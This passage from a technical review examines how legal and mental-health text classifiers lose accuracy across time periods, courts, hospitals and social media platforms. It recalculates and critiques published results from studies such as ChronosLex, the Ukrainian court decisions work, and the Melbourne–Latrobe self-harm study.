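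If each row is instead a model trained on one period alone, both measures of loss from the section on planning can be calculated from the matrix. The source drop, $M_{ii} - M_{ij}$, subtracts an entry from the diagonal entry in its row. The target drop, $M_{jj} - M_{ij}$, subtracts it from the diagonal entry in its column.

*Drift Happens* tests models on two kinds of non-legal text, Amazon reviews and scientific abstracts. In predicting star ratings from the reviews, models that read words in order had the lowest error on text from their own period, but their error grew fastest over time. The error of a simpler network that averaged the words grew more slowly. In sorting the abstracts by subject, the families of models trained on word embeddings scored within a point of one another and lost a similar 2.7 to 3.4 points in later periods. One encoder, DeBERTa-v3, was the steadiest model on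 reviews but among the least steady on abstracts, so a model's stability on one task does not reliably predict its stability on another. The encoders had also learned from text written after many of the training cut-offs, which probably makes them all look steadier than a model built at the time would have been.

Santosh and colleagues leave out the entries for earlier periods because they see little practical need for them. That is reasonable for classifying new legislation. But courts often apply the law as it stood when the events took place, and *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) argues that a model must still handle historical provisions when a task requires it. A classifier for such cases needs testing on periods both before and after the one it was trained on.

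### Training in order of time

Santosh and colleagues used six classification tasks. Four involved sorting legislation by topic, with 18 or 69 topics for UK legislation and 21 or 127 for EU legislation. The other two used European Court of Human Rights cases and involved predicting which articles of the convention the court found violated, or which articles the applicant said were violated. The researchers split each training set into an older and a more recent half and measured how far each half's vocabulary diverged from the test set's. They then trained a model on each half, with equal numbers of documents.

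| Task | Divergence, older half | Divergence, recent half | Macro-F1, older half | Macro-F1, recent half | Macro-F1, both halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK legislation, 18 topics | 0.314 | 0.264 | 72.9 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| EU legislation, 21 topics | 0.359 | 0.265 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 67.7 |
| Human rights, violated articles | 0.236 | 0.155 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 53.3 |

Divergence here means Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical vocabularies. Recent documents were closer to the test set in every case and made better training data, though on UK legislation the difference in scores was well within the variation between runs. Training on the older and recent halves together gave the best scores, so older documents still help even when they match the test set less closely.

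The researchers also compared vocabulary among documents with the same label. For the three tasks in the table, the divergence fell from 0.38 to 0.33, from 0.38 to 0.29 and from 0.31 to 0.25 between the older and recent halves. They use this as evidence against Chalkidis and Søgaard's view that drift comes mainly from changing label shares. The evidence is reasonable, but the levels of divergence need careful interpretation because small samples diverge by chance and each label has only a fraction of the documents. This may be why divergence is higher within labels than overall. Comparing two random samples from one period would provide a baseline.

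If recent documents are more useful, a developer might train on the archive from oldest to newest, which Santosh and colleagues call incremental fine-tuning. The model may then forget what it learned from older documents, which continual learning methods are meant to prevent. Experience replay mixes stored older documents into each new round of training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier periods. LoRA freezes the encoder and trains only small matrices added to it. The researchers also tried invariant methods such as IRM, treating windows of time as the sources that the model should ignore.

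The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the rolling splits. Standard training shuffles all the earlier documents together.

| Method | UK, 18 topics | UK, 69 topics | EU, 21 topics | EU, 127 topics | Violated articles | Alleged articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.0 | 55.6 | 64.7 | 35.6 | 51.4 | 47.2 |
| Incremental | 80.0 | 56.2 | 63.3 | 34.6 | 49.9 | 46.7 |
| Experience replay | 81.5 | 58.2 | 65.0 | 39.6 | 51.8 | 47.5 |
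| EWC | 81.4 | 58.1 | 65.2 | 38.7 | 52.8 | 46.6 |
| LoRA | 82.0 | 58.3 | 65.6 | 40.4 | 52.5 | 47.1 |
| IRM | 77.8 | 52.9 | 61.2 | 34.8 | 48.7 | 45.8 |

Training in chronological order alone helped on UK legislation and hurt everywhere else. Continual learning added 2 to 5 points on three of the tasks and little on the others. The researchers write that every continual learning method beat standard training on every dataset and score, but on the alleged articles task, both EWC and LoRA had a slightly lower macro-F1 than standard training. The comparison also lacks a LoRA model trained on shuffled documents, so it can't show whether LoRA gains from document order or just from changing fewer weights.

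Invariant methods scored lower than standard training on macro-F1 in all six tasks, but they did better on some other metrics for the human rights cases. For violated articles, all three invariant methods in the study raised micro-F1, which gives more weight to common articles. IRM raised it most, from 69.3 to 76.3. A court clerk who mostly sees the common articles might prefer the IRM model.

Chalkidis and Søgaard had reported large gains from the same method. With 69 UK topics, IRM raised macro-F1 on later laws from 36.6 to 59.6. But they grouped the data by label instead of by period, so IRM gave rare topics more weight. Giving every topic equal weight, without IRM's penalty, reached 56.1. On EU legislation with 100 topics, a sampler that balanced the topics in each batch scored 54.7, and IRM scored 54.8. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving rare topics more weight,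 which would help even if the data didn't change over time.

In the follow-up study, *LexTempus*, Santosh and Vuong (2025) moved from classification to next-word prediction. They trained GPT-2 on European judgments in the order the courts issued them, and added a small new module whenever the model's error jumped. Recent training text again beat an equal amount of older text, and using all of it worked best. *Asking For An Old Friend* objects that both approaches adapt only once new law appears in the training data. A prompted model can instead retrieve the current statute and read it along with the question.

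### Three periods of Ukrainian decisions

Ovcharov divided 428,000 Ukrainian decisions into 2008–2013 (pre-war), 2014–2021 (after the annexation of Crimea) and 2022–2026 (after the full-scale invasion), then trained each model on one period and tested it on all three. Within each period, the training set held the earliest 80% of decisions and the test set the latest 10%. The table gives macro-F1 for XLM-R Base, an encoder pretrained on text in about 100 languages.

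| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The pre-war model scored 20.3 points lower on decisions from the last period, 2022–2026, than on those from its own. A model trained on 2022–2026 decisions scored 60.3 on them, 13.4 points more than the pre-war model, and this difference is the target drop. The other 6.9 points reflect how much harder the later decisions were to classify, even for a model trained on them. A court that replaced its pre-war model could expect to recover about 13 points. The approximate 95% interval for that figure is wide, from 3 to 23 points, because there were only three seeds and the old model's scores varied a lot between them.

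The choice of measure also changes one of the study's main findings. Ovcharov concludes that pretraining on legal text makes models degrade less over time, because the two legal versions of XLM-R had smaller source drops.

| Model | Pre-war model on its own period | Later model on its own period | Pre-war model on 2022–2026 | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Base | 67.2 | 60.3 | 46.9 | 20.3 | 13.4 |
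| XLM-R Large | 68.2 | 59.1 | 41.0 | 27.2 | 18.1 |
| Legal-XLM-R Base | 49.1 | 56.3 | 37.9 | 11.2 | 18.4 |
| Legal-XLM-R Large | 54.2 | 56.2 | 42.0 | 12.2 | 14.2 |

The smaller legal model did worse on target drop than its general counterpart, while the larger one did better than its counterpart. The legal models' scores fell little mainly because they started low, as Ovcharov partly acknowledges.

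Testing on earlier decisions barely lowered performance. The model trained on 2022–2026 decisions scored 69.3 on pre-war ones, slightly above the pre-war model. Ovcharov suggests this is because legal language is additive, with new rules joining the old ones, so recent decisions still contain most of the earlier law. This is plausible, but the design of the test also favours this result. Each test set comes from the end of its period, so the pre-war test decisions date from around 2013 and those from the last period from around 2026. If decisions are spread evenly over each period, the forward test spans about 13 years and the backward test only about eight. Testing on decisions from the middle of each period would remove the imbalance.

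### How far to trust the Ukrainian figures

The labels come from a program that searches the operative part of each decision for set phrases. An earlier study checked the program on 273 documents. If these were spread equally over the three periods, an observed error rate of 5% in one period would have a 95% interval from about 2% to 12%. A reform that changed courts' standard wording could therefore have caused many wrong labels in one period that went undetected in the check.

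The mix of outcomes is a smaller worry. Dismissals make up 22% of the pre-war decisions and a third of the later ones, because Ovcharov used 50,000 decisions per outcome in the later periods. A higher share of dismissals should by itself raise the F1 score for that class, since fewer of the predicted dismissals would be wrong. Instead, the score fell by 21.8 points, more than for any other outcome, so something about dismissals or their labels must have changed. Ovcharov points to new grounds for dismissal under martial law. However, because the outcomes have equal shares in the later periods, those scores can't be used to predict performance on a court's ordinary caseload.

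Each model received only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the statement of facts. XLM-R splits Ukrainian legal terms into three to five tokens each. If every word split that way, 512 tokens would cover only 100 to 170 words. A change in how judges open the statement of facts could therefore lower the score even if the law and the disputes stayed the same.

A much simpler classifier, which counts words and weights them by how distinctive they are (TF-IDF), beat every neural model when trained and tested on the same period. It scored 86.5, 83.7 and 69.3 on the three periods. In Ovcharov's earlier study it lost 27.9 points when tested on later cases. If the two studies measured the loss in the same way, it would score about 59 on the last period, 12 points above the pre-war XLM-R Base. Part of its advantage may come from the verdict leaking into the input, since Ovcharov suggests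 that it picks up explicit outcome phrases from the full text. A tester would need to search the inputs for such phrases before treating any of these scores as predictions.

Some figures also differ between tables. The matrix gives XLM-R Base 67.2 on its own pre-war test set, but another table gives 64.4, and other figures that should match differ by up to 3.1 points. With the other table's figures, the source drop would be 17.5 points and the target drop 12.2. The losses by outcome fit these drops better. The largest loss is 21.8 and the smallest 10.4, so the average of the three can't exceed 18. The pre-war model does much worse on later cases with either set of figures, but differences of 2 or 3 points between models mean little.

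### Retraining in Ukraine

Ovcharov also trained models on the three periods in sequence. In chronological order, XLM-R Base's score rose from 43.2 to 59.7 on the latest decisions and from 65.0 to 71.2 on pre-war ones. In reverse order, its score on the latest decisions fell from 59.5 to 45.2. Chronological training does about as well on the latest decisions as training on that period alone (60.3), and the model also keeps, and slightly improves, its performance on older cases.

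Ovcharov recommends that courts update one model in chronological order. The experiments use only one or two random seeds, and they don't compare this method with training from scratch on all three periods shuffled together, which beat incremental training on four of the six tasks in ChronosLex. A developer who has enough compute to train both ways should compare the results.

### Benchmarks that already split by date

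*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) splits six of its seven tasks by date. For example, it trains on human rights cases from 2001 to 2016 and tests on those from 2017 to 2019, and for US Supreme Court cases the ranges are 1946 to 1982 and 1991 to 2016. The seventh task, on summaries of US rulings, has no dates. Swiss-Judgment-Prediction also tests on later years than it trains on. Santosh and colleagues cite both benchmarks as examples of chronological splitting, but Ovcharov wrongly includes them when writing that the main legal benchmarks use random splits.

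A published LexGLUE score already includes some loss from the passage of time, so subtracting another 20 points for ageing would count part of that loss twice. These benchmarks lack a matching score from the training years, so nobody can tell how large the loss is.

Replay has a limit with pretrained encoders. LexGLUE lists legislation and court cases among the texts used to pretrain Legal-BERT, the encoder in ChronosLex, so Legal-BERT may already have been pretrained on some of the "future" documents, though without their labels.

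### Other regions, languages and areas of law

Performance declined more slowly over time on Swiss data. Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer collected 85,000 decisions of the Federal Supreme Court and predicted whether the court would approve or dismiss an appeal. On German cases, macro-F1 was about 70 for 2015–2016 and 68.5 for 2017–2020, and it fell by about 2 points within the later period. A slower decline would be expected because Switzerland had no invasion or overhaul of its courts. But there is no score for the training years, 2000–2014, so any drop between those years and 2015 can't be measured.

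Other tests vary the region or area of law. In *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis (2022) trained separate models for eight regions and four areas of law, then tested each model on the other regions or areas. The last two columns below are derived from their scores.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score on own kind | Local model's score | Transferred model's score | Source drop | Target drop |
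|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | Eastern Switzerland | 65.5 | 66.9 | 65.6 | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| Lake Geneva region | Zurich | 69.8 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Lake Geneva region | Ticino | 69.8 | 66.0 | 67.6 | 2.2 | −1.6 |
| Civil law | Criminal law | 64.2 | 84.5 | 45.5 | 18.7 | 39.0 |
| Criminal law | Public law | 84.5 | 56.4 | 40.8 | 43.7 | 15.6 |

The region a model was trained on hardly mattered. In six of the eight regions, at least one model trained on another region beat the local one, usually by 2 points or less. A model trained on all regions together beat every local model, probably because it had far more training cases.

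Scores depended heavily on the area of law. A classifier that always predicts dismissal scores about 45, and the civil law model did no better than that in any other field. The criminal law model did even worse on public law, but it reached 55.8 on civil law and 61.1 on social law. The two measures of loss rank the last two transfers in the table in opposite order. Because criminal appeals are easy to predict and public law appeals are hard, the source drop understates how badly the civil law model did on criminal cases and overstates how badly the criminal law model did on public law.

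The effect of language is harder to isolate in Swiss cases because each case exists in only one language, and language varies by region. A model trained on French and Italian cases scored 58.4 on German ones, about 10 points below a model trained on German. A model trained on German and French scored 68.1 on Italian cases, 2 points above a model trained on Italian, since there were only 3,000 Italian training cases. MultiEURLEX allows a cleaner test because it contains the same 5,000 test laws in 23 official translations, so a tester can change the language and keep the laws, labels and dates the same.

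Niklaus and colleagues tested transfer between countries by training a model on 30,000 Indian Supreme Court cases, machine-translated into the three Swiss languages. It scored about 49 on Swiss appeals, no better than guessing. However, adding the same cases to the Swiss training data raised the average score from 71.3 to 72.0. The researchers attribute this gain mostly to the extra data rather than to any similarity between the two legal systems.

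Ovcharov (2026) repeated the test with a model trained on Swiss cases and applied to Ukrainian ones. The model scored between 33 and 36 on Ukrainian cases with two possible outcomes. If the outcomes are equally common, a model that always gives the same answer scores 33, so this one was probably predicting dismissal nearly every time, since most Swiss appeals fail. It had also barely learned the Swiss task, scoring 49.4 on Swiss test cases, while the Swiss researchers' best models reached 68 to 70. The result is therefore little evidence about whether legal knowledge transfers between countries.

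Training first on the Swiss cases still helped. After further training on pre-war Ukrainian decisions, the model scored 71.4, 65.0 and 50.1 on the three periods, up from 67.2, 55.2 and 46.9. The source drop stayed at about 21 points. Repeating the first stage with shuffled Swiss labels would show whether the gain came from Swiss law or only from more training on long legal texts.

### Prompted models and decisions they may have read

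Splitting by date works differently for a prompted model, because its developer has already trained it on text up to some cut-off date. For a model trained on text from 2024, a 2018 decision is in the past. Instructing the model to ignore later information doesn't reliably help. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a social security appeal that a US court decided in January 2018. Researchers told a model to use only information from more than two weeks before the decision. It gave the right answer with complete confidence, but all five claims in its explanation described the court's decision. With a method that checked the date of each claim and blocked later court records, the predicted probability moved from 0 to 0.15.

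Such cases may be uncommon. The same study found less leakage in legal prediction, on average, than in its other tasks, because models mostly relied on older precedent and the history of the case. *TEMPO* (2026) also reports low leakage on legal outcomes, between 0.1% and 4.0% depending on the method. But these rates are based on models' written explanations. A model could reproduce a memorized verdict and justify it with precedent alone, and this would not be counted as leakage.

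In *TEMPO*, searching for documents during a replay often increased leakage, even with a strict date filter, because material from after the cut-off still got through. Retrieval can therefore spoil a test of how a model would have performed in the past, although it keeps a deployed model up to date.

The safest test uses decisions published after the model's training cut-off. Law is well suited to this. Ukraine's register has grown by an average of more than 400,000 documents a month since 2006, so a tester could fill a test set within weeks. Published results of this kind for legal classification are still scarce, and they would be hard to interpret. A fall in score after the cut-off could mean that the model had memorised earlier outcomes or that the law had changed, and a steady score would not prove that memory played no part. *Test of Time* (2025) found no fall after the cut-off on questions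 in mathematics and physics, using eight models and 26 months of material, and questions whether comparing scores before and after the cut-off reliably detects contamination.

It includes pairs of models from the same developer with different training cut-offs, which suggests a better design for law. Suppose the older model's training data ends in 2023 and the newer one's in 2024. The older model scores 68 on decisions from 2024 and 66 on decisions from 2025, while the newer one scores 76 and 69. The newer model is 3 points better on the 2025 decisions, whose outcomes are in neither model's training data, and 8 points better on the 2024 decisions, whose outcomes could be only in its own. The extra 5 points probably come from its training data about 2024. Some of that may be legitimate knowledge of new statutes, so the tester should next remove names, dates and case numbers from the 2024 decisions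 and add the current statute to both prompts. If the extra advantage disappears when the identifying details are removed, the newer model was probably recognising the cases.

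## Testing classifiers of mental health text across services and platforms

Psychiatric services share almost none of their notes, whereas courts publish millions of dated decisions. Classifiers depend on those notes because no blood test shows that a patient is suicidal. In *Reviewing a Decade of Research Into Suicide and Related Behaviour*, Bittar, Velupillai and colleagues (2020) point out that much of the important information about a patient's care is in free text. Diagnostic codes are a poor substitute. In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite a review in which codes for intentional self-injury captured only 35.5% of cases on average, and more than a third of the coded cases were wrong.

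The labels also depend on the clinician. Cusick, Velupillai and colleagues (2022) note in *Portability of natural language processing methods to detect suicidality from clinical text* that there is no internationally agreed definition of suicidality and that psychiatrists document it as they were trained to. Only about 1.4% of the notes from Rozova and colleagues' main hospital describe current self-harm, so finding 500 positive notes means reading about 36,000. At the researchers' rate of up to 20 hours per 1,000 notes, that could take 700 hours.

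Social media posts are plentiful, but few come with a clinician's diagnosis, so researchers use proxy labels, such as the emotion a post expresses. A classifier can do well on these labels by recognising sadness and still miss depression, so its scores on posts are weak evidence of how well it would work on clinical notes.

### A self-harm classifier in a second hospital

Rozova and colleagues trained their classifier on 319,288 triage notes from the Royal Melbourne Hospital. Nurses write these short notes when a patient arrives at the emergency department. The classifier corrects spelling and expands slang, then uses 1,931 words and short phrases to estimate the probability of self-harm. The researchers also tested it at Latrobe Regional Hospital, about 150 kilometres away, which serves a mostly rural area. Annotators used the same definitions for both hospitals.

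| Test notes | Number | AUPRC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, 2012–2017 | 79,823 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Melbourne, 2018–2021 | 329,655 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Latrobe, 2012–2021 | 316,877 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The classifier's performance hardly changed on notes from four more years at the same hospital, but it fell on notes from another hospital. A tester who had only Melbourne's notes and split them by date would have found almost nothing wrong.

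Even at Latrobe, two common metrics, ROC-AUC and specificity, would not have revealed the problem. ROC-AUC was 0.99 and specificity rounded to 1.0 in all three tests, because nearly all the notes are easy to classify as not involving self-harm. The other figures imply that false alarms rose from about 3 to about 5 per 1,000 notes without self-harm.

Prevalence can't explain the drop in precision. Self-harm was slightly more common at Latrobe, at 1.7% of notes, which by itself would have raised precision from 0.79 to about 0.82. Resampling Melbourne's notes to match Latrobe's prevalence would therefore have shown precision rising instead of falling.

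The system's main use is to track how much self-harm occurs in the population, so false alarms and missed cases can cancel out in the total. They nearly did over the whole period at Latrobe, where the classifier flagged only about 3% more notes than there were cases. But precision dropped between early 2017 and early 2019, which inflates the count, and sensitivity declined from the second half of 2020, which reduces it. The system could therefore show a fall in self-harm that never happened.

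The researchers attribute the loss partly to case mix, because more of Latrobe's patients seem to have poisoned themselves with medication. *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (Chen, Conway and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, compares notes from the same two hospitals and puts more weight on wording. The main themes were similar, but the two hospitals shared only 213 of the words that best identified self-harm, out of 472 in Melbourne and 365 at Latrobe. Latrobe's distinctive phrases included "under section 351", which refers to the police power to apprehend someone under Victoria's Mental Health Act. Melbourne's included "recent relationship breakdown", perhaps because its emergency department has a mental health team and Latrobe's does not. Some of the mismatch probably reflects sample size, because Melbourne had more than twice as many notes and so more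 words could pass the significance test.

A tester could help separate the two explanations by marking each positive Melbourne note as poisoning or injury, resampling the notes to match Latrobe's proportions, and scoring the classifier again. If AUPRC stayed near 0.84, the balance between poisoning and injury would not explain the loss.

Training on Latrobe's notes alone gave an AUPRC of 0.85, but only with all six years of notes from 2012 to 2017. The researchers estimate the labelling effort for those years at 6,320 hours. At their stated rate, however, 6,320 hours would cover all ten years of notes, and the 171,170 notes from the six years would take about 3,400 hours. Either way, few regional hospitals could spare that much staff time. Adding the same notes to Melbourne's training set gave only 0.81, so pooling hospitals didn't help as pooling regions did for Swiss court cases.

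### Violence risk in two Dutch institutions

Menger, Spruit and colleagues had earlier run this kind of test in both directions in *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment* (2019). They used notes from before admission and the first day in hospital to predict whether a patient would be violent during the rest of the first four weeks. The data covered 3,189 admissions to a university hospital in Utrecht and 3,253 to a general psychiatric hospital in the Rotterdam area. Violent incidents occurred in 9.1% of the Utrecht admissions and 7.7% of the Rotterdam ones. The table gives ROC-AUC for the Dutch classifiers and AUPRC for the Australian one.

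| Trained at | Used at | Score on own site | Local model's score | Transferred model's score | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | Rotterdam | 0.797 | 0.764 | 0.643 | 0.154 | 0.121 |
| Rotterdam | Utrecht | 0.764 | 0.797 | 0.722 | 0.042 | 0.075 |
| Melbourne | Latrobe | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Rotterdam's own classifier flagged 242 admissions, including 83 of the 247 violent ones. The classifier from Utrecht flagged 246, including only 33 of the violent ones. Specificity barely differed (0.947 and 0.929), so that measure alone would not have shown that the Utrecht classifier detected far fewer violent admissions.

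The patients differed in many ways, including mean age (34 in Utrecht and 46 in Rotterdam) and the share of men (48% and 64%). Utrecht had a ward for mood disorders, and the Dutch word for "dejected" was a sign there that a patient would not become violent, but it was not among Rotterdam's 20 most reliable terms. The wording also differed, with "colleague" and "door" prominent in Utrecht and "staff" and "office" in Rotterdam.

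Some of the apparent difference in patients may come from diagnostic practice. Utrecht recorded a "mood disorder" for 18.2% of admissions and Rotterdam for 0.3%, yet Rotterdam recorded "depressive disorder" slightly more often. Rotterdam also had no recent diagnosis for 43% of admissions, compared with 25% in Utrecht. A tester who matched the two hospitals on recorded diagnoses could therefore end up comparing different kinds of patients.

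Few researchers followed this example. *Machine Learning for prediction of violent behaviors in schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (2024), a systematic review, found that none of the studies it covered included external validation.

### Two definitions of suicidality

Cusick and colleagues exchanged programs between King's College London and Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. Both programs search for suicidal phrases and discount those with a negation such as "not". People wrote the rules by hand, so errors are easier to trace to their causes than with a trained classifier. The London test set had 4,911 documents about 500 autistic adolescents. The New York set had 837 notes about only 30 patients, from a group with depression or antidepressant prescriptions.

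The London program's best macro-F1 was 0.85 in London and 0.68 in New York. The New York program scored 0.87 in New York and 0.72 in London. London had two versions of its program, with different lists of negations and similar modifiers, and the 0.85 and 0.68 appear to come from different versions. The version that did best in London seems to have scored only 0.53 in New York, although the paper is inconsistent about which version got which New York score. Choosing the better version after seeing the New York scores is oracle selection, and it would understate the loss as 17 points instead of 32.

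Part of the loss came from a difference in definitions. London's definition included any suicidality, past or present, while New York's included only current suicidality. Of the London program's 206 errors in New York, 45 were past episodes that it flagged by design. This is concept shift, because the correct label for a past episode differs between the two cities. Another 20 errors came from the abbreviation "SI", for suicidal ideation, which was missing from the London program's list of phrases. When the New York program was tested in London, 529 of its 1,398 errors involved phrases it didn't look for, such as "end his life". After excluding the errors they expected from the programs' designs, Cusick and colleagues calculated an F1 of 0.83 in both directions.

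Either program would still make those errors at a hospital that installed it without adapting the rules. The adjusted score is useful for deciding what to repair, and the unadjusted score for deciding whether to use the program as it is.

### Retrained methods and language models

Some recent studies repeat a method at a second hospital but train a new model instead of testing the original one there. In *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes* (2025), Bunnell, Tsalatsanis and colleagues trained a new neural network in Florida, using a method that some of them had developed at another institution. It detected current self-harm with a ROC-AUC of 0.99, close to the original result. The researchers wanted to test a trained model at another site, but funding and regulations prevented it.

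Three of the five most important words in a simpler model came from the name of Florida's Baker Act, which allows emergency detention for a mental health examination. A hospital outside Florida would seldom use these words. The most important word was "ed", for emergency department. Patients with self-harm codes had mostly emergency notes and the controls had mostly progress notes, so a model could score well partly by recognising an emergency visit. Drawing the controls from emergency patients would test for this shortcut without data from another hospital.

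The labels were also imperfect. Two medical students read the notes of 200 patients with a self-harm code and found no documented self-harm for 39 of them. On a reviewed sample of 400 patients, the network's ROC-AUC against the corrected labels was about 0.95. The difference from 0.99 suggests that the network had partly learned to reproduce the coding.

A classifier can perform well overall on notes from several sources and still miss mentions of suicidal ideation in one of them. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (2026), the source of the notes had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but LLaMA-3.3-70B found all the mentions of suicidal ideation in one collection and only 80% in another. Every other model tested also had lower sensitivity in the second collection. Safety tests should therefore report results for suicidal ideation separately.

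A classifier's performance can depend as much on a note's specialty as on its institution. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) describes a model trained on obstetric notes to judge whether wording about patients is biased. Many of the model's errors on notes from outside the training institution involved psychiatric text, where a phrase like "appropriately dressed" is routine in a mental state examination. The researchers suspect that the change in specialty lowered performance more than the change in institution. A hospital with both obstetric and psychiatric notes could test this on its own data.

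Similar variation appears when models combine text with other data. In *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening* (2026), ROC-AUC ranged from 0.926 to 0.991 across sites. At the weakest site, precision was 0.694, so about three in ten positive results were wrong. The researchers mainly blame differences in sample composition and inclusion criteria.

Privacy rules still keep much of this work inside one organisation. For *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* (2026), researchers ran a language model entirely within the secure systems of an NHS trust in Oxford. A smaller model first flagged notes that seemed to mention self-harm, and experts labelled 1,352 of the flagged notes. This saves labelling time, but the sample contains none of the self-harm notes that the first model missed, so the study's sensitivity figures cover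 only the second step. To estimate how many cases the two steps miss in total, a tester would also need labels for a random sample of unflagged notes.

### Proxy labels on social media

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) reported in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* that depression classifiers lost substantial accuracy when applied to a platform other than the one they were trained on. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) audited four encoders, examining ranking, calibration, statistical significance, differences between platforms, and the words the predictions relied on.

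They trained the encoders on 35,556 posts from Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, with the labels normal, depression, anxiety and stress. The test sets were 6,257 Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets with emotion labels. The researchers relabeled sadness as depression, fear as anxiety and anger as stress. The table gives ROC-AUC averaged over the four classes, before and after fine-tuning on 625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets.

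| Model | Kaggle | Reddit | Reddit, fine-tuned | Twitter | Twitter, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.984 | 0.645 | 0.819 | 0.596 | 0.770 |
| RoBERTa | 0.987 | 0.637 | 0.862 | 0.603 | 0.805 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.983 | 0.685 | 0.846 | 0.611 | 0.961 |
| GoEmotions-RoBERTa | 0.985 | 0.703 | 0.925 | 0.605 | 0.822 |

The last model's Reddit scores are not independent, because its developers had already trained it on the same collection of comments.

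These losses combine a change of platform with a change in what the labels mean. The test counts an angry comment about a football match as "stress" and a calm comment by someone with depression as "normal". The fine-tuning results suggest that the change in labels matters a great deal. The best score on each platform after fine-tuning came from a model already trained to recognise emotions, and one such model reached 0.961 with only 286 tweets. One would expect this if the test mainly measures emotion recognition, although the fine-tuning used a single seed.

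Pall and Yadav argue that the labels can't explain the failure, because the losses stayed about the same when they regrouped the categories. But sadness, fear and anger still count as signs of a mental health problem in every grouping, so the comparison doesn't test that assumption. Two of the groupings also have identical losses for all four models, which suggests that they are the same calculation.

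The Kaggle score may be inflated. The collection combines posts from several platforms, and if most of the depression posts came from one platform and most of the normal ones from another, a model could score well by recognising the platform. This would be the same confounding as in the two-hospital example, and resampling could reveal it if the collection records each post's platform.

Text length is another difference that a tester could simulate. Kaggle posts average 118 words, Reddit comments 14 and tweets 19. Cutting the Kaggle posts to 14 words and scoring the models again would show how much of the loss comes from the shorter text.

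The audit's fairness comparison is between platforms, and the study doesn't compare people by sex, age or ethnicity. The largest gap on Reddit was in depression, where the sensitivity of BERT and RoBERTa was 83 percentage points lower than on Kaggle, so they found at most 17% of the Reddit comments labelled as depression. Judging by the paper's baseline score, about 81% of the Reddit comments count as normal. Labelling every comment normal would therefore be more accurate than using any of the four models, whose accuracy was 75% to 79%.

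The models were also far too confident. On Twitter, BERT classified 46% of the tweets correctly, but its calibration error implies an average confidence of roughly 97%. Dividing its raw scores by a constant fitted to 286 labelled tweets reduced the calibration error from 0.51 to 0.03, but barely changed how well it ranked the tweets. Fine-tuning on the same tweets raised ROC-AUC by 0.17, so a developer with a few hundred new labels should usually fine-tune the model as well as rescale its scores.

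Training a model on several datasets doesn't necessarily make it work well on a new one. In *SynSym* (2026), models that identify psychiatric symptoms did relatively poorly on a third dataset even after training on two others. Models trained on artificial examples from the paper's method did consistently well on all three. If annotators defined symptoms differently in each dataset, combining the datasets could give the model conflicting labels.

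### What one service's notes can simulate

A tester with notes from a single service could have produced some of these changes in advance:

| Change | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Self-harm in 1.7% of notes instead of 1.4% | Resample positive and negative notes |
| Case mix | More self-poisoning, or more patients with addictions | Resample, if the service has enough such patients |
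| Note type | Psychiatric instead of obstetric notes | Split by type, if the service writes both |
| Definition | Current suicidality instead of any suicidality | Relabel, if annotators recorded the timing |
| Local terms | "Section 351", "Baker Act", "SI" | Rewrite, once someone supplies the terms |
| Diagnostic practice | Clinicians who would diagnose the same patient differently | None |

Even where resampling is possible, it can leave too little data for a precise test. Substance-related disorders made up 11.5% of Rotterdam's admissions but only 3.1% of Utrecht's (99 of 3,189). Resampling Utrecht's data to match Rotterdam's share, while keeping all 99, would leave about 860 admissions. At Utrecht's usual rate, about 78 of these would involve violence, enough to estimate sensitivity only to within about 10 percentage points either way.

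Rewriting can add another health system's vocabulary only if the tester knows it. A language model could put "Baker Act" into notes from Melbourne, but a tester there wouldn't know to ask for it without seeing notes from Florida or talking to staff who work there. A glossary from the new service would help, but it wouldn't show how often police bring patients to hospital, so the tester would also need local counts.

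Diagnostic practice is the hardest to simulate, because it affects both the labels and what the notes contain. A clinician from the new service could relabel the old notes, but would see only what the original clinician asked about and wrote down. If the original clinician never asked about past trauma, rewriting the note can't reveal what the patient would have said.

Very few tests simulate distribution shift in psychiatric records, and none of Tan and colleagues' six datasets contains such records. Testers instead use public substitutes such as intensive care notes, the mentions of drug use in SHAC, speech transcripts from people with dementia, and social media posts. These are adequate for testing whether a training method keeps a classifier from relying on a known shortcut, but they can't show how much accuracy a suicide-risk classifier would lose in another psychiatric service.

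Services that can't share notes can still share the code for a test. The two teams in Cusick and colleagues' study sent each other only code and instructions, and each ran both programs behind its own firewall. The preparation took at least ten meetings over five months. A tester could also send a resampling script this way, or a prompt for a language model that the other hospital already runs on its own computers.

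## How closely simulated shifts match real ones

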